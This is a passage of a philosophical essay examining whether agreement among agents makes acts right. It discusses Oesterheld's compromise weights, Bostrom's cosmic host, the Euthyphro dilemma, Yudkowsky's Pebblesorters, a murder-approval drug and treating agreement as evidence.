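*u*\* = *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*ᵢ measures how well things go by agent *i*'s values and *λ*ᵢ is that agent's weight. Setting every weight to 1 doesn't settle the matter, because multiplying an agent's utilities by 100 describes the same preferences but gives them 100 times the influence. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 removes that problem but creates another. If a beggar and a millionaire then count equally, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's goals and gets little in return, so she has no reason to join.

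Oesterheld therefore suggests weights that give everyone the same expected gain from compromise, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes, but he leaves the exact formula open. Either way, the beggar's poverty limits what he can get, as Otto's lawyer limited what Iris could get. A commenter on the essay *acausal normalcy* similarly argues that more powerful beings seem to have less interest in such cooperation. Uncertainty about who is strongest may reduce the problem.

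As a partial remedy, Oesterheld suggests settling the weights before learning one's position. Suppose Ana gets utility 2 from a unit of strawberry cake and 1 from a unit of vanilla, and Ben has the opposite taste. A machine will make strawberry or vanilla with equal probability, and each of them can then take 1 unit or send the other 1.2. If each takes their own unit, Ana's expected utility is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they agree to give all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more, she gets 2.2 units when it is strawberry and none when it is vanilla, so her expected utility is 4.4/2 = 2.2.

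If the machine turns out to make vanilla, Ana would do better by going back on the plan. Oesterheld thinks she should have committed to it beforehand. Agents who ignored their own wealth in the same way might protect the beggar, but a millionaire would have to set aside what she already knows about her wealth.

**Learning the agents' values** is largely guesswork. Oesterheld would start with humans, especially those who accept his reasoning, and then ask which of their values biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce elsewhere. He would also consider how agents would want their own values to improve. He warns that this step is easy to abuse. For example, a mother might argue that everyone would put her son first if they spent enough time with him. Uncertainty about the agents' values makes the compromise hard to act on, but broad measures, such as encouraging cooperation and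 moral reflection, might serve many of them.

Such cooperation is prudence, even when it looks like kindness. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists playing the same game, with each dollar replaced by an hour in which to torture a slave. If they all defect, the slave is tortured for 100 hours (20 × 5), and if they all cooperate, for 760 hours (20 × 38). Cooperation is rational for the sadists, but Oesterheld says the moral choice would be to defect. The philosopher Gary Drescher had hoped to base morality on this kind of reasoning, but Oesterheld distinguishes caring about others from helping them to get what one wants.

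### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that distant and powerful beings may give us moral reasons as well as prudential ones. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation in which we live. He thinks such a host probably exists, and that its members may have developed norms, much as people and countries do. These norms could arise because some members meet, because others predict one another's choices and adjust their own, or because they came to want similar things as they developed. His main question is what kind of superintelligence humans should build, and he argues for one that would respect these norms.

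The host's members are the agents who count most, and humans are not obviously among them. Bostrom leaves open how votes should be weighted. He mentions one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He thinks we should not insist on the scheme we find fairest, since the cosmic order may already have its own. This is modest, but the choice of scheme matters a great deal. If a civilisation with a trillion times our energy has a trillion times our votes, our preferences will barely affect the result.

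We can't ask the host what its norms are. Bostrom recommends considering how a question would look to observers with other evolutionary origins, and keeping resources available until we, or a superintelligence, know more. An earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), guesses that we should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, cooperate where everyone can gain, and not insist too much on our own way. These are reasonable guesses about beings that value cooperation. But a considerate human would recommend similar things, so it is hard to tell how much we have learned about the host.

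Respecting the norms would be prudent if the host can affect us or things we care about. Bostrom also gives three kinds of moral reason. First, the norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what makes acts right. Second, we might owe the host some deference, as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open because everyone else wants it open. Third, the host might know more about morality than we do. Only the first moral reason makes this a theory on which agreement grounds rightness.

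If the first is correct, the host's power becomes a moral problem. Bostrom accepts that powerful agents have more influence over norms, and asks whether the weak would then have to endure whatever the strong choose to do. He points out that norms protecting the weak can still develop, such as when one part of an elite needs ordinary people's support against another. Powerful agents who care about the weak can also use their influence to protect them.

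Both have happened among humans, but neither has to happen everywhere. An elite seeks support only from those who can give it, so it has no reason to seek the support of hens.

Bostrom also considers a world whose people adopted the norm "might makes right". He suggests that mistreating the powerless there might still be wrong, because our word "wrong" may keep its present meaning, as "right" did in the case of the pill that made murder attractive. This reply helps with an imaginary world, but not if the actual host holds that norm. If the host's norms determine what is right, a stronger civilisation that wiped us out for our sunlight would then be doing nothing wrong.

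## Why agreement should settle what is right

Suppose the class of agents is clear, the weighting is fair, and every agent counted would choose, when fully informed, that Ana keep her promise to Ben. These proposals need nothing more, but we can still ask why the agents' agreement would make keeping the promise right.

### Euthyphro's definition

Plato raised a similar question in the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro, who claims to know what piety is, tells Socrates that pious acts are those the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel about right and wrong, so the same act could be both pious and impious. Euthyphro then revises his definition to say that an act is pious if all the gods love it. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

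Socrates' question to Euthyphro about the gods also applies to other agents. They might choose that Ana keep her promise because keeping it is right, or keeping it might be right because they choose it. Euthyphro preferred the first answer, and Socrates showed that it does not fit his definition of the pious as what all the gods love. The same argument applies to Ana's promise if we define right action by what agents would choose.

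1. The agents choose keeping the promise because it is right.
2. "Right" means "what the agents choose".
3. So the agents choose keeping the promise because they choose it.

The conclusion explains nothing, so the theorist has to give up either the first claim or the definition.

A theorist who gives up the definition needs moral facts that do not depend on anyone's choices, which the theory was meant to avoid. The agents would only detect those facts. Such facts can seem puzzling. If rightness were an invisible mark on certain acts, it would be hard to see why anyone should care about it. It would also be odd if moving the mark could make murder right while the killing and the grief stayed the same. A believer in moral facts can say instead that acts are right because of ordinary features, such as Ben's need for help. That view is more sensible, but agreement plays no part in it.

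If the theorist keeps the definition instead, the agents must choose for some other reason or for none. If they choose for no reason, their agreement has no more authority than a thousand coins all landing heads. If they choose helping Ben because he can't move the piano alone, that reason seems enough to make helping him right, whether or not they choose it. Critics of Scanlon argued similarly that agony is reason enough not to torture.

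The theorist can answer by comparing morality with law. A council might set a speed limit of 20 miles an hour outside a school because children cross the road there. The children's safety is the councillors' reason for voting, but the limit is law because the council voted for it. Before the vote, driving at 25 was dangerous but legal. Similarly, Ben's trouble with the piano could be the agents' reason for choosing, while their choice makes the act right.

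This is a good reply to the charge that agreement is redundant, but it raises the question of what gives the agents authority. The council's vote makes law only because other laws put it in charge of the road. If a chess club voted unanimously for the same limit, the law would not change. The theorist has to explain why the agents are more like the council than the chess club. Another moral rule giving them authority would not help, since on this theory that rule would also need their agreement.

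### An objective answer to a chosen question

Roko thought that universality supplied the authority, since anyone could check what nearly all agents find useful.

Yudkowsky accepts that "How many agents do X?" has one correct answer once its terms are fixed, but he thinks Roko mistook that objectivity for a reason to ask the question. "How much health is there in this region?" also has one correct answer if we define health precisely. If an objective answer were enough to make a question morally decisive, measuring health would be as good a basis for ethics as counting agents.

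The imaginary Pebblesorters in Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) illustrate the point. They care above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. A leader, Biko, once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over several centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered all those heaps, including Biko's original. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

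Yudkowsky never states the rule, but a heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. A group called the Heap Relativists infers from the fighting that no heap is really incorrect, and that opinions about heaps have merely drifted over time. They are wrong, because the factors of 91 don't depend on anyone's opinion.

With enough information and time, the Pebblesorters would presumably agree about every heap, which is the kind of convergence Smith hoped to find among rational agents. But humans have no reason to scatter a heap of 91, and learning that there were a trillion Pebblesorters for every human would not give us one. Yet a two-thirds rule that counted all these agents equally would make it right for us to scatter the heap.

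A Pebblesorter who hears "7 times 13!" feels that the matter is settled. We can see at once that the argument persuades only someone who already cares about primes. Yudkowsky thinks Roko reacted the same way to the claim that nearly all agents would do something. A mind that wants only paperclips can accept that claim and see no reason to change its goals. Yudkowsky calls whatever makes an argument persuasive to a particular mind that mind's framework. He thinks people easily overlook their own because they use it to judge everything else.

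The standard also does badly when applied to itself. Suppose someone says that an act is right when two thirds of all possible agents would choose it. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of those agents would not be moved by this standard. If he is right, fewer than two thirds would choose to live by it. The standard is about acts and need not apply to itself, so this is not strictly a contradiction, but it is awkward for a theorist whose only reason for trusting the standard is that agreement matters. Even if enough agents did choose the standard, that would not help much, because people who doubt that agreement settles moral questions would also doubt that it settles this one.

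Yudkowsky holds that every moral argument depends on something in the mind it persuades, and he regards even his own concern for health and happiness as human in origin. So he has not shown that caring about universality is a mistake. He suggests that humans evolved to expect a valid argument to persuade anyone, and a person with that instinct may reasonably give wide agreement some weight. But agreement is then just one of the things we care about, along with health and friendship, and it can't be what makes the others worth caring about.

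### What Roko conceded

Roko resisted at first, saying that criteria "rooted in reality itself" might single out some values as special. After long thought, he accepted most of the criticism and called objective morality nonsense. He wrote that finding a system of values compelling because it is universal is itself a preference, which one can reject. He thought one could probably still make sense of values that were "canonical" in some objective way, but he no longer saw why anyone should care.

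Roko may have conceded too much. An argument persuades only people who are disposed to find it compelling, but that does not show that its conclusion is a matter of preference. The same is true in arithmetic, where someone like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise can always refuse to accept an argument. But Roko's concession does undermine his own reason for favouring universal values. He favoured them because they seemed not to depend on anyone's preferences, yet that reason depended on one of his own.

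### A pill that makes everyone approve of murder

Suppose somebody puts a drug in the water supply that makes everyone approve of murder. The drug doesn't affect people's knowledge or reasoning, and they would still approve of murder after any amount of reflection. If murder is right whenever most living people would approve of it under ideal conditions, the drug has made murder right.

It would do so abruptly. Suppose the class contains 100 people, the threshold is 67, and five already approve of murder. A man who wants to kill his rival without doing wrong gives the drug to 61 of the others. 66 people then approve, so the killing would still be wrong. If he gives it to one more person, the killing becomes right, though the rival wants to live as much as before and his family would grieve just as much.

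Smith's theory counts every possible rational agent, not only those who exist. The people the drug would produce are already possible, so if they can be fully rational, their approval of murder prevents unanimity whether or not anyone ever makes the drug. Whether the drug affects Firth's theory depends on what he means by a normal observer. If he means a typical one, a drug that changed everybody would change which observers count as normal.

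Bargaining theories do better at first. People who approve of murder may still not want to be victims, so they could agree to ban it for their own safety. For them to agree to allow murder, the drug would also have to stop them from minding their own deaths.

### Fixing "right" to our actual responses

*Response Dependence* notes the common reply that our responses in the actual world determine what is moral. If a drug made ripe tomatoes look blue to everyone, we might say they were still red, because by "red" we mean how things look to people as they are now. The theory of extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to a pill that would make one person want to murder, and a theorist can extend it to a whole community's responses.

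Let *C*(*d*, *s*) be "yes" if people with dispositions *d* would approve of murder in situation *s*, and "no" otherwise. Let *a* be the dispositions we actually have, *b* the ones the drug would give us, and *s* the situation after everyone has taken it. If rightness depends on the dispositions people have in the situation, the relevant value is *C*(*b*, *s*), which is "yes". If it depends on our actual dispositions, the relevant value is *C*(*a*, *s*), which is "no". On the second theory, the poisoner's plan fails because murder would still be wrong after the drug, although nobody would disapprove of it.

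Most of us want that verdict, but any other community can get its own verdict in the same way. Suppose the people of an island have always approved of killing strangers and would still approve after full reflection. They fix "right" to their actual dispositions, as we fix it to ours. When they say that killing a shipwrecked sailor is right, they speak truly in their language, just as we speak truly in ours when we call it wrong. They could even describe our disapproval of murder as the effect of something we drank.

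Lewis had this worry about his own theory, and did not think fixing the reference of the word "value" removed it. He wrote that if we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, we would have used the word in the same way and said truly that those things were values.

The theorist could count the islanders along with us, but their responses differ from ours, as Ana's differed from Otto's about hens. Egan (2012) warns in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* that theories like Lewis's may then leave either no values or a different set for each group.

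A defender can point out that we still have a practical disagreement with the islanders, because we want the sailor to live and they want him dead. But a theory that grounds rightness in agreement was also supposed to give moral disputes a shared subject. Believers in independent moral facts have a related problem, which *Normative realism* examines. If people would never agree, even under ideal conditions, it is hard to explain how they all refer to the same property when they say "right".

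The choice of date matters too. If a slaveholding society had fixed "right" to its responses in 1700, its members could have dismissed their descendants' hatred of slavery just as they would dismiss the effect of a drug. The defender will want to say that the abolitionists' arguments improved people's responses while the drug in the water merely changed them, but that requires an account of what counts as an improvement.

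### Why idealise?

Most theories of this type count only the responses of agents who are better informed or reason better than actual people. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this restriction.

He compares it to checking the time on a watch. It makes sense to replace a weak battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong. This reason for improving a procedure applies only if there is a right answer that does not depend on the procedure.

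We have good reason to consult informed agents rather than ignorant ones if they are better at detecting what is right. It is less clear why we should prefer them if agents' responses create what is right, since the responses of ignorant agents might do this equally well. Enoch thinks that theorists who hold this second view face a dilemma. They can count people's actual desires, which fits the idea that desires create value but gives bad results, because people want all sorts of things out of ignorance. Or they can count idealised desires, which gives better results, but the natural reason for idealising assumes that desires track value instead of creating it.

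The theorist could defend idealising by saying that it gets the right answers. Enoch replies that many different theories could be made to give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The theorist could instead point to ordinary practice, as Lewis did, since people who are unsure whether something is worth having try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume there is something to find out. He concedes that his objection does not defeat a theorist who admits to revising our ordinary idea of value.

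Sobel defends idealising in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). He focuses on theories of what is good for a person, though he thinks his points extend to reasons for action. In one example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. He argues that information matters because it shows people what an option would really be like, and that without it they want something they have only imagined.

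Sobel compares this with finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure toothpaste does not affect the first spoonful. They do this to learn how she responds to the ice cream itself. They have no favourite result, and can run the test without knowing which flavour is which. He adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to reach approved answers would be unlikely to appeal to a fully informed self, because it is so hard to know what such a self would want.

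Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reason still seems good enough to justify giving agents information about their options, but theories of right action usually require more. Accurate information gives no reason to exclude the desires of sadists who know exactly what their victims feel, to require impartiality or benevolence, or to prefer a tidy set of desires to an untidy one.

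The same limit applies to the drug in the water. Sobel could discount an approval of murder that depended on not realising what murder is like, but people who take this drug fully realise what it is like. The theorist has to appeal to something besides information to call the drug's effect a corruption and the effect of the abolitionists' arguments an improvement.

### Agreement as evidence

The natural reason for idealising is available again if agreement is only evidence of what is right. Someone who takes this view need not claim that everyone will find the moral facts. In *Moral Realism without Convergence*, McGrath (2010) argues that moral realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence, such as the claim that people who knew every moral truth would agree about morality.

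Smith accepts that a realist could hold that moral facts may be hidden even from ideal reasoners, but he rejects this view for his own purposes. He thinks moral facts are supposed to let everyone get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and hidden facts could not do this. His argument gives a reason to want moral facts that people can discover, but it does not show that the actual moral facts are discoverable.

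How much agreement tells us depends on how people reached it. Suppose each of *n* judges has a probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. If we begin with even odds and all *n* judges give the same answer, the odds that they are right are

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^*n* to 1.

The table applies this to nine judges who all say that Ana should keep her promise.

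| How the nine judges reached their view | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each 60% reliable | 97% |
| In three groups of three, with each group copying one 60% reliable member | 77% |
| All copying one 60% reliable judge | 60% |
| Independently, each 50% reliable | 50% |
| Independently, each 40% reliable | 3% |

The judges are unanimous in every row. When they copy one another, nine opinions may be no better evidence than one. When they are unbiased but guessing, their agreement is a coincidence and isn't evidence either way. When each is more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because they all grew up with the same prejudice, their unanimity is strong evidence that they are mistaken.

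*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes several ways people can come to agree without tracking the truth. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light and reported very different movements, but their reports converged once they had to give them in front of a group. A speaker's looks can also affect whether people agree. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. When one people occupies another's land, the occupiers' institutions can deprive the minority of the means to sustain and defend their own moral views, so later generations agree with the majority partly because they have heard little else.

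Judges can therefore fail to be independent even if they never meet. They may share a bias because human brains evolved under similar pressures, or because their societies each needed soldiers. We also have to ask whether the judges would have given a different answer if the truth had been different. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks they would have in the case of slavery, which he says people abolished because it was unjust. Bernard Williams allowed that people might come to agree about ethics, but thought that, unlike agreement in science, this would not be because they had been guided by how things actually are.

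Treating agreement as evidence also gives us a principled way to weight the agents, which theories that ground rightness in agreement lacked. If the judges' errors are independent, each judge's answer should have a weight of

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Five dissenters who are each right 60 per cent of the time have combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the single judge outweighs them. Six would have about 11.4 to 1 and would outweigh the judge. A mind that would reject a claim whether or not it was true has zero weight, so its dissent no longer affects the result, however many such minds are possible.

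To use these weights, we have to know how reliable the judges are. Unlike weather forecasters, whom we can check against the weather, moral judges can be checked only against other moral judgements, including our own. Perhaps the best we can do is look for people who agree despite having different backgrounds and something to lose by agreeing. If Otto, who loves roast chicken, came to think on his own that killing the hen was wrong, his opinion would be better evidence than the same opinion from another guest who had never liked chicken and had just been talking to Iris.
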